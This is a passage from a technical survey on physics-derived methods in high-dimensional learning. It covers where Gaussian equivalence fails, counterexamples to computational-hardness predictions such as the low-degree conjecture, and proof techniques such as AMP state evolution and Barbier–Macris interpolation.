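Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, state Gaussian equivalence for models that turn an input x into p features φ(x) and predict with a weighted sum θ·φ(x). Training chooses the weights θ by minimizing a loss plus a penalty on large weights. The true label depends on one or more hidden quantities, such as a teacher's output. The substitution replaces the features and hidden quantities with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. The claim is that the training and test errors stay the same in the high-dimensional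 limit.

This requires much less than the assumption that failed in matrix factorization. The errors depend on the features only through the predictions θ·φ(x), so the features need not be jointly Gaussian in every respect. Each prediction is a sum of many terms, so a central limit theorem plausibly applies. But θ depends on the training data, and training might produce one of the rare weight vectors for which the sum is not Gaussian. A proof therefore has to show that the central limit theorem holds for all the weight vectors that training could plausibly produce.

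The rest of such a proof can replace the features of each training example with their Gaussian substitute, one example at a time. One shows that each replacement changes the result by much less than 1/N, where N is the number of examples. After N replacements all the data are Gaussian, and the total change still goes to zero.

The best-studied case is random features, where φ(x) is the output of a neural network layer with random weights that stay fixed during training. Mathematicians have proved Gaussian equivalence for it when the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions grow in proportion. The result can be very simple. Take d inputs that are independent standard Gaussians and a ReLU feature max(0, w·x), where w is a random vector of length 1. For the purpose of calculating errors, this feature behaves like

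0.40 + 0.50 w·x + 0.30 × (independent standard Gaussian noise).

The noise stands for the nonlinear part of the ReLU function. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the nonlinear parts of different features are almost uncorrelated, and training can't combine them into anything useful. Such a model therefore learns only the linear part of the teacher's rule.

Wen and colleagues list further theorems that cover certain models of neural networks trained close to their starting point, and ridge regression with random features when the number of examples grows as a power of the dimension. They also cite many numerical studies in which the Gaussian calculation accurately predicted the behaviour of much more complicated features, including those of trained neural networks and real data.

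### Where the Gaussian substitute fails

Wen and colleagues first saw in simulations that the substitution can fail for random features themselves. With about d² features and d² examples, rather than about d of each, the nonlinear parts of the features matter because there are enough of them for training to combine. Whether the substitution works then depends on the teacher and the loss.

One experiment used 50-dimensional inputs, ReLU features and 1,250 training examples. It compared two teachers, a polynomial of the input along a single direction and a polynomial with random coefficients spread over all directions. Both had the same means and covariances with the features, so the Gaussian calculation predicted the same errors for both. With squared loss in training and testing, the prediction was correct for both teachers. When either loss was of another kind, it was still correct for the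 random polynomial but failed for the single-direction one.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the true value is f = (g² − 1)/√2, where g is the input along the one direction that matters, and the model predicts f plus an independent Gaussian error of variance 1. The Gaussian substitute replaces f with a Gaussian variable that also has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error is 1 in both cases, because here it depends only on means and covariances. If the model is used only to predict whether f is positive, the error rate also depends on the shape of f's distribution. The Gaussian calculation gives an error rate of 25%, but the true rate is about 28.7%, because f is skewed and is positive only 32% of the time.

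The fix is to leave the part of the features that depends on the special direction unchanged and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables. Wen and colleagues proved that this mixed model gives the correct training and test errors for random features with about d² features and examples, for a large class of teachers and losses. The model is still simple enough for exact calculation. The failure was found through a numerical comparison, as in matrix factorization, but this time a proof established the correction and the conditions under which it works.

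Replacing non-Gaussian noise with Gaussian noise can fail too. *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a matrix of moderately low rank in which a random fraction of the entries are corrupted. In the limit of large matrices, the singular values of the data are distributed as they would be under Gaussian noise of the same variance, so a method that only shrinks singular values can't distinguish the two kinds of noise. But if 15% of the entries are corrupted, the other 85% are exactly right, and an algorithm that exploits this can sometimes remove the error completely. Larger corruptions can make recovery easier because they are easier to detect.

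The algorithm of He and colleagues alternates between shrinking the singular values and cleaning up individual entries. To predict its error, they too need a form of Gaussian equivalence, because the proof techniques for ordinary message passing do not apply directly. They state it as a numbered conjecture and specify exactly which quantities should match: the distribution of singular values, the errors of the shrinking step and the statistics of individual entries. They then prove when the predicted error goes to zero, a result that holds for the algorithm itself if the conjecture is true. In simulations with matrices of 2,000 rows and columns, the algorithm's errors closely followed the prediction.

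### A correct formula for the wrong data

Kabashima and colleagues specified their model of the data completely, but their formula for that model was wrong. Trying to prove the formula would have exposed the error. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the formulas for Gaussian features were right, but the features did not behave like Gaussian ones. A proof could not have exposed this problem, because a theorem about Gaussian features is true whether or not real features resemble them.

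The theorems on Gaussian equivalence close part of this gap by showing that some non-Gaussian features can be replaced with Gaussian ones, but they have assumptions of their own. The random-feature theorem of Wen and colleagues requires the inputs to be independent standard Gaussians and the first-layer weights to be random. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, and training changes the weights of a real network. When the Gaussian calculation matches the errors of a model trained on real data, the match is an observation about those data, and the theorems don't guarantee it for other data sets.

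A match with the Gaussian calculation for one loss also does not show that the calculation will hold for another. In the 50-dimensional experiment, the curves for squared loss agreed with the Gaussian calculation for both teachers, even though the predictions for one of them were clearly not Gaussian. Checking only the squared loss would have given no reason to expect the failure in classification. The mixed model is also hard to apply to real data, because it requires knowing which few directions of the input determine the label, and nobody knows these for real images.

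Gaussian equivalence implies that the trained model's predictions θ·φ(x) on fresh inputs are approximately Gaussian, which anyone with the model and some test data can check by plotting their distribution. Wen and colleagues did this for both teachers, and the distribution was close to a bell curve for the random polynomial and visibly skewed for the single direction. A skewed distribution rules out the Gaussian substitution, but a bell-shaped one doesn't establish that the predictions and the true signal are jointly Gaussian, which the calculation also requires.

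## Predictions of computational hardness that turned out too broad

The 2016 formula for matrix factorization describes the best possible learner, with no limit on computing time. Physicists also predict limits on what fast algorithms can achieve. Several of these predictions have failed, even where the formulas behind them were correct.

A fast algorithm here means one that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. For the student-teacher perceptron with weights of ±1, the best possible student makes no errors above 1.249 examples per weight, but approximate message passing (AMP) needs 1.493. Physicists call the range in between the hard phase. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová, 2022) explains it by treating the replica-symmetric free energy as a function of m, the overlap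 between an estimate and the hidden weights. In the hard phase this function has two peaks. The higher peak, at large m, gives the best possible error. AMP starts without information, at m = 0, and climbs to the first peak, which is the lower one. The peaks are equally high at 1.249, and the lower one disappears at 1.493. Water can similarly stay liquid below its freezing point even though ice is the more stable state.

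All of this describes AMP, and it is a conjecture that every other polynomial-time algorithm also fails in the hard phase. One theorem supports the conjecture by showing that a broad class of iterative algorithms built like AMP cannot beat AMP. Physicists also tried to improve AMP by making it account for clusters of solutions, but this did not help here, although it had worked for random logic puzzles. Algorithms that move step by step through the space of candidates, such as gradient descent, often do considerably worse than AMP.

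A theorem about one class of algorithms doesn't settle whether others can succeed. No one can yet prove hardness for every polynomial-time algorithm, because such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Physicists have also misplaced the boundary of hardness before. They initially dismissed the point where the lower peak disappears as unphysical and expected clusters to stop algorithms well beyond it. The proof that a few equations track AMP exactly showed that AMP starts to succeed at this point.

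### Exact equations

The oldest counterexample uses parity constraints. Each constraint gives the sum of three unknown bits, modulo 2, and a hidden assignment satisfies all of them. The physics calculation gives a hard phase, but Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves the problem in polynomial time. With 1,000 unknowns, Gaussian elimination needs little more than 1,000 equations. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, reports that methods based on simple statistics of the data need about n^(3/2) equations for n unknowns, or about 32,000 in this case.

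Elimination stops working as soon as a few equations are wrong, because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. If 1% are wrong, a sum of 100 equations is right 57% of the time, and a sum of 500 is right 50.002% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Researchers believe the noisy version really is hard below about n^(3/2) equations.

Phase retrieval was a more surprising case because it does not look like a system of linear equations. The aim is to find a vector w with d entries from measurements yᵢ = |xᵢ·w|, where the xᵢ are known random vectors and the signs of the products are lost. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021), Song, Zadik and Bruna solve it with d + 1 exact measurements, fewer than AMP needs. An earlier algorithm had done the same, and both use the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) method, which finds short vectors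 in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

The first step turns the lost signs into a puzzle about whole numbers. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are computable numbers λᵢ for which Σ λᵢxᵢ = 0. Taking the inner product with w gives

Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢ = 0,

where the sᵢ are the missing signs and everything else is known. Suppose that d = 2, the vectors are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the measurements are 1, 1 and 5. Four times the first vector minus the other two is zero, so 4s₁ − s₂ − 5s₃ = 0. Up to reversing all the signs, the only solution is +, −, +. The equations w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ = −1 then give w = (2, −1).

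With 101 measurements there are 2^101 sign patterns, too many to try. The second step therefore builds a lattice from all vectors of the form

(M Σ λᵢyᵢtᵢ, t₁, …, t_{d+1}),

where the tᵢ are whole numbers and M is enormous. The correct signs make the first entry zero, which leaves a vector of length √(d + 1). For random measurements, any other choice of t, apart from multiples of the signs, gives a nonzero sum that M makes huge. LLL guarantees only a vector at most about 2^(d/2) times longer than the shortest one, but with a large enough M nothing else in the lattice is that short.

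Small noise makes this method fail, because the correct signs then give a sum slightly different from zero and M magnifies the difference. A smaller M does not help, because LLL can then return a wrong combination. At d = 100, the LLL guarantee allows combinations with whole-number coefficients up to about 2^50. With 101 coefficients, there are more than 10^1500 such combinations, and some of them come within about 10^(−1500) of zero by chance. The guarantee therefore fails unless the measurements are accurate to roughly 1,500 decimal places.

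*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a clustering problem. Each data point belongs to one of two groups, with coordinate +1 or −1 along a hidden direction and Gaussian noise in every other direction. The labels satisfy Σ λᵢxᵢ = 0, where xᵢ is now the label of point i, and LLL recovers them from d + 1 points. The best earlier polynomial-time methods needed about d² points, which at d = 100 means 10,000 instead of 101. Several kinds of lower bound had suggested that this could not be improved. However, the algorithm must store each number to billions of binary digits at d = 100.

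There is good evidence that noise can make a learning problem hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, not just LLL. Song and colleagues also study a neuron whose output is a rapidly oscillating cosine of w·x. LLL learns it from d + 1 examples if the noise is exponentially small. If the noise shrinks only like a power of 1/d, a polynomial-time learner would yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

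### Tensors and the Kikuchi repair

In tensor estimation, AMP performs worse than other algorithms even when the data are very noisy. The data are an N × N × N array with entries λxᵢxⱼxₖ plus noise of variance 1, where each hidden xᵢ is +1 or −1. A simplified version of AMP multiplies the array by its current guess along two of the three directions and uses the result as its next guess. If the current guess has a small overlap m with the hidden x, the next has an overlap of about λNm². A random guess has an overlap of about 1/√N, so the overlap grows only if λ is above roughly 1/√N.

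A spectral method, which uses the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, works with a weaker signal than AMP needs. It flattens the array into N rows of N² numbers and builds the matrix from the inner products of every pair of rows. Apart from a constant on the diagonal, the signal contributes an eigenvalue of λ²N³ to this matrix, and the noise contributes eigenvalues up to about 2N^(3/2). The signal's eigenvalue exceeds those of the noise once λ is above roughly N^(−3/4). For N = 10,000 and ignoring constant factors, AMP needs λ = 0.01, the spectral method 0.001, and a search with unlimited computing time 0.0001.

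AMP keeps a separate estimate of each xᵢ. In 1951 Ryoichi Kikuchi proposed free energies that describe groups of variables jointly, and in 2019 Wein and two co-authors used them to correct the physics prediction. For four-way arrays, the simplest case, their method builds a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to groups of ℓ indices. If exactly four indices belong to only one of the groups S and T, the matrix entry is the data value at those four, and otherwise it is zero. Without noise, this value is λ times the product of all the xᵢ in S and all the xᵢ in T, because shared indices occur twice and xᵢ² = 1. The products over the groups therefore form an eigenvector, from which one can recover x up to sign.

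Using larger groups makes it possible to detect weaker signals but increases the running time. With N = 100, there are 4,950 groups of two and 3.9 million groups of four. Wein writes that this hierarchy reaches the best known trade-off between signal strength and running time, whereas AMP has no setting that trades one for the other.

The repair has so far worked only for tensors and a few related problems. It does not cover planted clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network of n nodes. AMP finds them only when k is at least √(n/e), which is 607 nodes in a network of a million. Slower polynomial-time algorithms succeed when k is any fixed fraction of √n, however small.

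### Isolated solutions that algorithms avoid

Physicists have also inferred hardness from how solutions are arranged. For a binary perceptron that must store random patterns without a teacher, Krauth and Mézard found in 1989 that each cluster of solutions is a single weight vector, and Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima concluded in 2014 that typical solutions are isolated from each other.

A rough count with 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns, both with entries of ±1, shows why. Flipping one weight changes each pattern's weighted sum by 2, while a typical sum is around 100. Dozens of patterns have a sum of exactly 2, and the flip reduces about half of them to zero, so the new weight vector is almost certainly not a solution. An algorithm that searches by small changes would seem to have no path to follow.

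Yet simple algorithms find solutions when the number of patterns is well below capacity. In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and colleagues explained this with a replica calculation that favours solutions with many others nearby. They found dense clusters that contain a vanishing share of all solutions. Solutions with a safety margin can have close neighbours, because if every sum is at least 10, any four weights can be flipped and every pattern will still be classified correctly. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly later proved that when there are few patterns per weight, a large connected cluster exists and a fast algorithm finds solutions in it.

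The description of typical solutions was correct, but it was wrong to assume that an algorithm must find a typical one. Other geometric signs of hardness have misled people in the same way. A gap in the possible overlaps between good solutions provably stops many algorithms, but Wein notes that such a gap also occurs in the easy problem of finding shortest paths. Some versions of the binary perceptron may still be hard, and lattice problems provide evidence that this is true of a version in which the sums must be close to zero.

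### Low-degree polynomials as a test of hardness

Computer scientists have developed another test, which handles tensors and planted clique correctly. It asks whether a polynomial of low degree in the data can distinguish data with a hidden signal from pure noise. Counting the triangles in a network, for example, is a polynomial of degree 3. The advantage of a polynomial f is

|E_signal f − E_noise f| / √(Var_noise f),

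and if it stays bounded for every f up to a certain degree, researchers take the problem to be hard.

The usual limit on the degree is slightly above log n, because polynomials of about that degree can approximate most spectral methods. Suppose a matrix with 1,000 rows has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 when there is only noise, and a signal adds an eigenvalue of 1.1. The sum of the 74th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree 74 in the matrix's entries. With noise alone, the sum is below 1,000, but the signal's eigenvalue contributes 1,156. Wein expects polynomials of similar degree to approximate AMP in most problems too. His survey lists dozens of problems in which the test agrees with the best known algorithms, and he calls this record "a resounding success".

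In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned the test into a precise conjecture. It requires the pure-noise data to have independent entries and the data with a signal to have the same distribution after any relabelling of the nodes. It also replaces a small constant fraction of the entries with fresh noise, to rule out methods like Gaussian elimination. Under these conditions, a bounded advantage was supposed to mean that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds.

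Wein's list of counterexamples includes problems with parity constraints and problems solved by the LLL algorithm, which the noise condition in Hopkins's conjecture excludes. It also includes error-correcting codes without the required symmetry, noise with extreme outliers, signals only just above a spectral threshold, and the problem of inferring the root of a tree from its leaves. These also fall outside the conjecture. A result from 2025, about seven years after Hopkins proposed the conjecture, is the one counterexample that falls within it.

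Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the conjecture's general form by hiding the values of a polynomial in a network. About log n of the n nodes carry the key information, and a random relabelling hides which ones they are. For every ordered choice of that many nodes, their algorithm applies list decoding, a technique for reconstructing a polynomial from mostly wrong values. This takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is more than polynomial time but far less than the general form predicts. The polynomial-time version remained open until July 2026, when Mao (2026) disproved it in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

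Mao gives each node a hidden vector of bits and applies a random algebraic rule to each pair of vectors to determine whether their nodes are linked. No small set of these vectors is linearly dependent, so any small set of links looks exactly like independent coin tosses, and low-degree polynomials have zero advantage. The successful test uses about log n nodes as anchors and √n others. Each of the others gets a column containing its links to the anchors and products of several of these links. The columns are linearly independent in a random network, but in Mao's network they must be dependent because they lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are columns.

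This test uses Gaussian elimination but works despite noise. Each column depends on only about log n links, so at a small enough noise rate many columns contain no errors. These error-free columns outnumber the dimensions of the space they lie in, so they are linearly dependent, and adding noisy columns cannot change that.

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) describes a simple problem that the low-degree test wrongly predicts to be hard. A small fraction of the data points lie exactly at zero or on a hidden line, and the rest have widely varying lengths. Low-degree polynomials miss this pattern, but an algorithm can detect it, even with noise, by looking for points near zero or for two points on the same line through zero. The example falls outside Hopkins's conjecture because the pure-noise data do not have independent entries, but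 researchers often apply the test to such problems. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) adds noisy parity problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm although the test suggests exponential hardness. These problems also fall outside the conjecture, because they lack the symmetry it requires.

The conjecture does hold under the strongest possible symmetry, where any rearrangement of the entries leaves the distribution unchanged. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves a version of this special case. It holds because data that pass the test are then statistically almost indistinguishable from noise, even with unlimited computing time.

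### Noise-tolerant and near-linear algorithms

Gamarnik and colleagues, who knew of the parity and LLL examples, suggested in 2022 that AMP might be optimal within a narrower class, either polynomial-time algorithms that tolerate noise or algorithms whose running time is proportional to the size of the data. The counterexamples compare with these conditions on noise and running time as follows, where "near-linear" means linear up to a few logarithmic factors.

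| Problem | Prediction that failed | What succeeds | Tolerates noise | Near-linear time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity constraints | Hard phase | Gaussian elimination | No | No |
| Phase retrieval | Hard phase | LLL | No | No |
| Tensor estimation | AMP is optimal | Spectral method | Yes | Yes |
| Points on a hidden line or at zero | Low-degree test | Search for dependent points | Yes | Yes, for points at zero |
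| Mao's network | Low-degree test | Rank of a matrix | Yes, at small rates | Yes |

Each condition on its own excludes the first two rows but not tensors, which Gamarnik and colleagues exclude separately. They expect AMP to be optimal only when the signal strength scales with N in the same way as the weakest signal that unlimited computing could detect. For three-way tensors, that weakest signal scales as 1/N, but efficient algorithms start to work only at N^(−3/4). The low-degree test fails in the last two rows, and only Mao's network refutes Hopkins's conjecture. Neither example refutes the claim about AMP, but they show that requiring an algorithm to be fast and tolerate noise does not rule out clever algebra or a simple search for coincidences.

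The noise condition corrects the scope of the prediction. It is justified even without the counterexamples, since real data are noisy and the cryptographic results show that a little noise can make an easy problem hard. Excluding tensors is closer to giving up part of the claim. There is a reason for the exclusion, since the two-peak picture compares AMP with the best possible learner at a single scale of signal strength. But it removes a well-known failure by definition, and someone studying a new problem has to know the weakest detectable signal before applying the prediction.

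It is also hard to say which problems count as noisy. The clustering problem of Zadik and colleagues has Gaussian noise in every direction but one, and LLL exploits that one. Planted clique is noiseless in Hopkins's sense, because replacing a small fraction of the links would destroy the clique. Zadik and colleagues point out that the low-degree evidence is therefore better support for the hardness of a noisy variant, where the hidden group has unusually many links, than for the hardness of planted clique itself. Many other hardness results assume that planted clique is hard.

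The student-teacher perceptron has the same weakness, since its labels are exact. LLL does not obviously apply, because it needs equations and a label of ±1 gives only an inequality. If a new algorithm succeeded between 1.249 and 1.493 by exploiting exact labels, it would contradict the broad prediction but not the version restricted to noise-tolerant algorithms, and the value 1.493 would remain correct for AMP.

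Hopkins's conjecture failed because it was precise enough for someone to construct a network that met every condition. Mao suggests that a repaired version should exclude algebraic structure that stays detectable after noise, but leaves open how to define such structure. Gamarnik and colleagues pose their narrower claims as questions and give no general definition of robustness to noise. This makes the claims harder to refute, so the lack of a refutation is weaker evidence for them than it was for Hopkins's conjecture, which stood for seven years.

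## Proof techniques that were reused for new problems

Mathematicians proved that a few scalar equations exactly predict the error of approximate message passing (AMP) in large systems, although AMP is not the best algorithm for every problem. They have since used that theorem on problems far from physics. Some defenders of rigor value such tools more than the confirmation of any single formula.

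Montanari (2026) writes in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* that the mathematical work on spin glasses confirmed and clarified the physicists' ideas and laid the foundation for extensions beyond physics. His claim needs checking against particular cases because he wrote the article to mark Talagrand's Abel Prize and helped develop several of the tools himself. Approximate message passing (AMP), interpolation and Gaussian comparison inequalities are useful test cases because they have different origins.

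### The correction term in message passing

AMP takes a large random matrix and repeatedly multiplies a vector by it. In the simplest version, the matrix A is symmetric with n rows, and its entries are Gaussian with variance 1/n. Each step computes

x_new = A f(x) − b f(x_old),

where f is a function that the user chooses and applies to every entry, x_old is the vector from one step earlier, and b is the average of f′(xᵢ) over all entries.

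The algorithm subtracts a correction term because it uses the same matrix A at every step. If someone redrew A each time, every entry of A f(x) would be a sum of many small independent terms, and therefore Gaussian. Reusing A feeds each entry's earlier value back into it. At the previous step, entry i contributed Aᵢⱼ f(x_old,i) to entry j. This changed f(xⱼ) by about f′(xⱼ) Aᵢⱼ f(x_old,i), and the next multiplication sends the change back to entry i with another factor of Aᵢⱼ. Since Aᵢⱼ² is 1/n on average, the changes returned from all j add up to b f(x_old,i), which the correction subtracts.

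For example, let f(x) = x and start from a vector u whose entries are all 1. Without the correction, two steps give A²u. Its entries have mean 1 instead of 0, because each diagonal entry of A² is a sum of n squares of average size 1/n. Here b = 1, so the correction subtracts u and leaves entries with mean 0 and variance 1, as if the second step had used a new, independent copy of A.

With the correction in place, the entries of x behave like independent Gaussians with mean 0 and some variance τ². One number then describes the whole vector, and it follows the recursion

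τ²_new = E f(τG)²,

where G is a standard Gaussian. This is state evolution.

When the data contain a signal, state evolution also tracks how much of it the algorithm has found. Suppose the data are Y = (λ/n)θθᵀ + A, where the hidden entries of θ are +1 or −1. AMP uses Y in place of A, and the entries of x behave like μθ + τG, with

μ_new = λ E[θ f(μθ + τG)] and τ²_new = E[f(μθ + τG)²].

Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021), in *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, give the best f for this problem, tanh(μx/τ²). The two equations then reduce to one for the signal-to-noise ratio γ = μ²/τ²:

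γ_new = λ² E tanh(γ + √γ G).

At λ = 1.7, the leading eigenvector of Y, suitably scaled, estimates θ with a mean squared error of 0.35. If AMP starts from that eigenvector, γ settles at about 2.36 and the error falls to 0.18, because AMP uses the fact that the entries of θ are ±1.

The correction came from physics, where it is called the Onsager reaction term and appears in Thouless, Anderson and Palmer's equations for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. *Approximate message-passing decoder and capacity-achieving sparse superposition codes* (2015), which applies AMP to error-correcting codes, describes the term as essential to the algorithm's performance. AMP can also be derived from belief propagation, a method that Robert Gallager introduced in the 1960s for decoding. In belief propagation, each variable sends every other variable a separate message that leaves out what the recipient just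 reported. This keeps a variable's own information from being sent back to it, but takes about n² messages for n variables. *Message-passing algorithms for synchronization problems over compact groups* (2016) obtains AMP by sending one message per variable and subtracting the information that returns to its sender as a result. Montanari notes that physicists had long known recursions like those of belief propagation, but used them to calculate averages and never regarded them as algorithms.

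### What the proof of state evolution added

Researchers relied on state evolution before anyone had proved it. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) uses it to predict how well AMP recovers a mostly zero signal from a few measurements. The paper lists several advantages over the replica method, such as assumptions that simulations can check, and adds that the success of state evolution "calls for new mathematical ideas". The standard argument for message passing requires a network with few short loops, but in this problem every variable interacts with every other.

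*The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) proved state evolution for Gaussian matrices using a technique that Erwin Bolthausen had developed for spin glasses. After a few steps, the state of the message-passing algorithm depends on the matrix only through the products already computed. In directions perpendicular to those already used, the matrix is still independent noise, apart from constraints due to its symmetry. One can therefore analyze each step as if most of the matrix were newly drawn.

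The theorem requires that the starting vector not depend on A, that f not change too abruptly, and that the number of steps stay fixed while n grows. Later proofs extended state evolution to matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries and to matrices whose distribution does not change under rotation, although the latter need a different correction. Other proofs allow the number of steps to grow slowly with n. In a finite system, the correction cancels only the leading part of the echo, and bounding the remainder is the main difficulty in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026).

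Statisticians have used the theorem to analyze methods other than AMP. The Lasso fits a linear model by minimizing

½‖y − Xβ‖² + c Σ|βᵢ|,

where the penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe a version of AMP for this problem. Its correction is the previous residual multiplied by the number of nonzero coefficients and divided by the number of examples. This is again an average derivative, since the function that shrinks the coefficients has slope 1 where a coefficient survives and 0 elsewhere. Bayati and Montanari later proved that this version of AMP converges to the Lasso solution. State evolution therefore gives the exact error of the Lasso, whatever software computes it. Feng and colleagues consider this insight more important here than AMP's speed. Ding and Sun used AMP in a similar way when they ran it inside their proof about the binary perceptron.

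### An algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

The Parisi formula gives the ground-state value of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, about 0.763 per spin, but doesn't show how to find an arrangement of spins that comes close to it. Setting each spin to the sign of the corresponding entry in the leading eigenvector of the coupling matrix A gives 2/π ≈ 0.637 per spin, or 83% of the optimum. Semidefinite programming, a standard tool in computer science, does no better. *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) proved that a new form of approximate message passing (AMP) gets within any fixed percentage of the optimum, using a number of operations proportional to n², where n is the number of spins.

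The design follows a picture that physicists developed in the 1980s, in which near-optimal arrangements form clusters within clusters, like the leaves of a tree. A cluster's center is the average of its members. The average of the center's squared entries measures how far down the tree the cluster lies, from 0 at the root to 1 at a single arrangement. The step from a cluster's center to the center of one of its subclusters is perpendicular to the vector from the origin to the larger cluster's center.

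Montanari's algorithm follows such a path without being given the tree. It starts close to the zero vector and takes small steps, each perpendicular to the current position, so that every step adds the same amount δ to the average squared entry. The entries stay approximately between −1 and 1, so when the average square approaches 1, nearly all of them are close to +1 or −1 and the algorithm can round them. The Parisi formula determines how far each entry should move, given its history. The proof uses state evolution to show that the steps are perpendicular and that the total energy gained equals the Parisi value.

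Montanari's theorem assumed that the tree has no missing levels, meaning that every overlap between 0 and the largest one occurs. Otherwise the path would have to jump across a gap. Physicists widely believed the assumption in 2018, but nobody had proved it, so the theorem was conditional. In July 2026, Lopatto's *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* proved the assumption for every temperature below the transition, without a magnetic field.

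Lopatto's argument supposes there is a gap between overlaps a and b. The optimality conditions for the Parisi formula involve a function Γ with Γ(a) = a and Γ(b) = b, whose slope is at most 1 at both points. Lopatto showed that within a gap the slope can only fall and then rise. It would therefore stay below 1, and Γ could not increase from a to b. He gave a second proof in October, in *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field*. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote a proof of the zero-temperature version, which Chen (2026) published in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*. A later form of the algorithm, by Ahmed El Alaoui, Montanari and Mark Sellke, relies on the zero-temperature version.

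These theorems about the algorithm do not give the number of spins at which the guarantee begins, or how the running time grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, answer both questions for a modified algorithm. With probability at least 1 − α, it comes within a fraction ε of the optimum whenever

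n ≥ K ε⁻² log²(e/ε) log(K/α),

and it needs about n²/ε operations. Halving ε thus doubles the work and somewhat more than quadruples the required size. For El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke's algorithm, the size that Herman and colleagues can prove sufficient grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε.

The improvement comes from replacing the correction term. The new algorithm makes each vector perpendicular to the earlier ones before multiplying it by A, then adds random numbers that make the results exactly Gaussian at finite n. The guarantee is still incomplete because Herman and colleagues do not give a value for the constant K, so one cannot calculate the required size for a given ε. They also do not count the computation needed to evaluate the functions in the Parisi formula, and they assume a consequence of the no-gap condition as a hypothesis.

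### Interpolation for Bayesian inference

Guerra's interpolation gave only one of the two bounds needed to prove the Parisi formula. Barbier and Macris found that in Bayes-optimal problems, changing the interpolation path is enough to give both bounds.

Their example is again the recovery of s from the noisy matrix sᵢsⱼ/√n + √Δ zᵢⱼ. As t goes from 0 to 1, the noise variance of the matrix rises as Δ/(1 − t), until the matrix is useless. Meanwhile the learner receives a separate measurement of each sᵢ, whose signal strength has grown to (1/Δ)∫₀ᵗ m(u) du by time t. The path therefore ends with n separate one-number problems. Let F be the free energy of the original problem with its sign reversed, D(r) the same quantity for one number at signal strength r, and R the overlap between s and a draw from the posterior. In the limit of large n, differentiating along the path and integrating gives

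F = D(m̄/Δ) + (1/4Δ) ∫ m(t)² dt − (1/4Δ) ∫ E⟨(R − m(t))²⟩ dt,

where m̄ is the average of m(t) over the path.

If m is constant, the last term can only lower F, so F is at most D(m/Δ) + m²/4Δ for every m. The replica formula is the minimum of this expression over m, so it is an upper bound on F. For the lower bound, Barbier and Macris let m vary so that it equals the average overlap at each point. The last term is then the variance of the overlap, which goes to zero in the Bayes-optimal setting. The average of m² is at least m̄², where m̄ is the average of m, so F is at least D(m̄/Δ) + m̄²/4Δ, which is at least the replica formula.

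Setting up this path requires knowing in advance which simple problem it should end with, and the replica calculation provides that problem. Physicists had been applying replicas to Bayesian inference for about two decades, but the proof was new, and researchers soon adapted it to tensors, generalized linear models and models of multilayer networks. *The adaptive interpolation method for proving replica formulas* (2019) describes the technique as still in its infancy for sparse systems. An older extension of interpolation does cover random satisfiability, a sparse problem in which each constraint involves a few true-or-false variables. It proves that the physicists' free energy is a bound, even in cases where nobody has proved that the bound is exact.

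Interpolation has also helped to prove limits on algorithms, which Guerra's theorem did not mention at all. When the tree of near-optimal arrangements has missing levels, Montanari's type of algorithm stops short of the true optimum. Its best value comes from a modified Parisi formula, which minimizes over functions that may decrease as well as increase. (In the original formula they can never decrease, because they describe a probability distribution.) For example, if the energy comes from triples of spins and the spins vary continuously on a sphere, the algorithm reaches

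∫₀¹ √(6t) dt ≈ 1.633

per spin, while the true maximum is about 1.657.

Brice Huang and Mark Sellke proved that a much broader class of algorithms cannot do better, namely those for which the overlap between the outputs on two correlated inputs is nearly the same every time. Huang and Sellke imagine running such an algorithm on a tree of correlated inputs and use Guerra's interpolation to bound the average energy of the outputs. Physicists' calculations give the true maximum, and this result adds the best value that these algorithms can reach.

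### Replacing a matrix with two vectors

Gaussian comparison inequalities did not come from spin glass physics. Yehoram Gordon proved the relevant one in the 1980s while studying the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. It concerns problems of the form

min over x, max over y of yᵀAx + f(x, y),

where A is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians. The inequality compares this value with that of a simpler problem,

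min over x, max over y of ‖x‖ g·y + ‖y‖ h·x + f(x, y),

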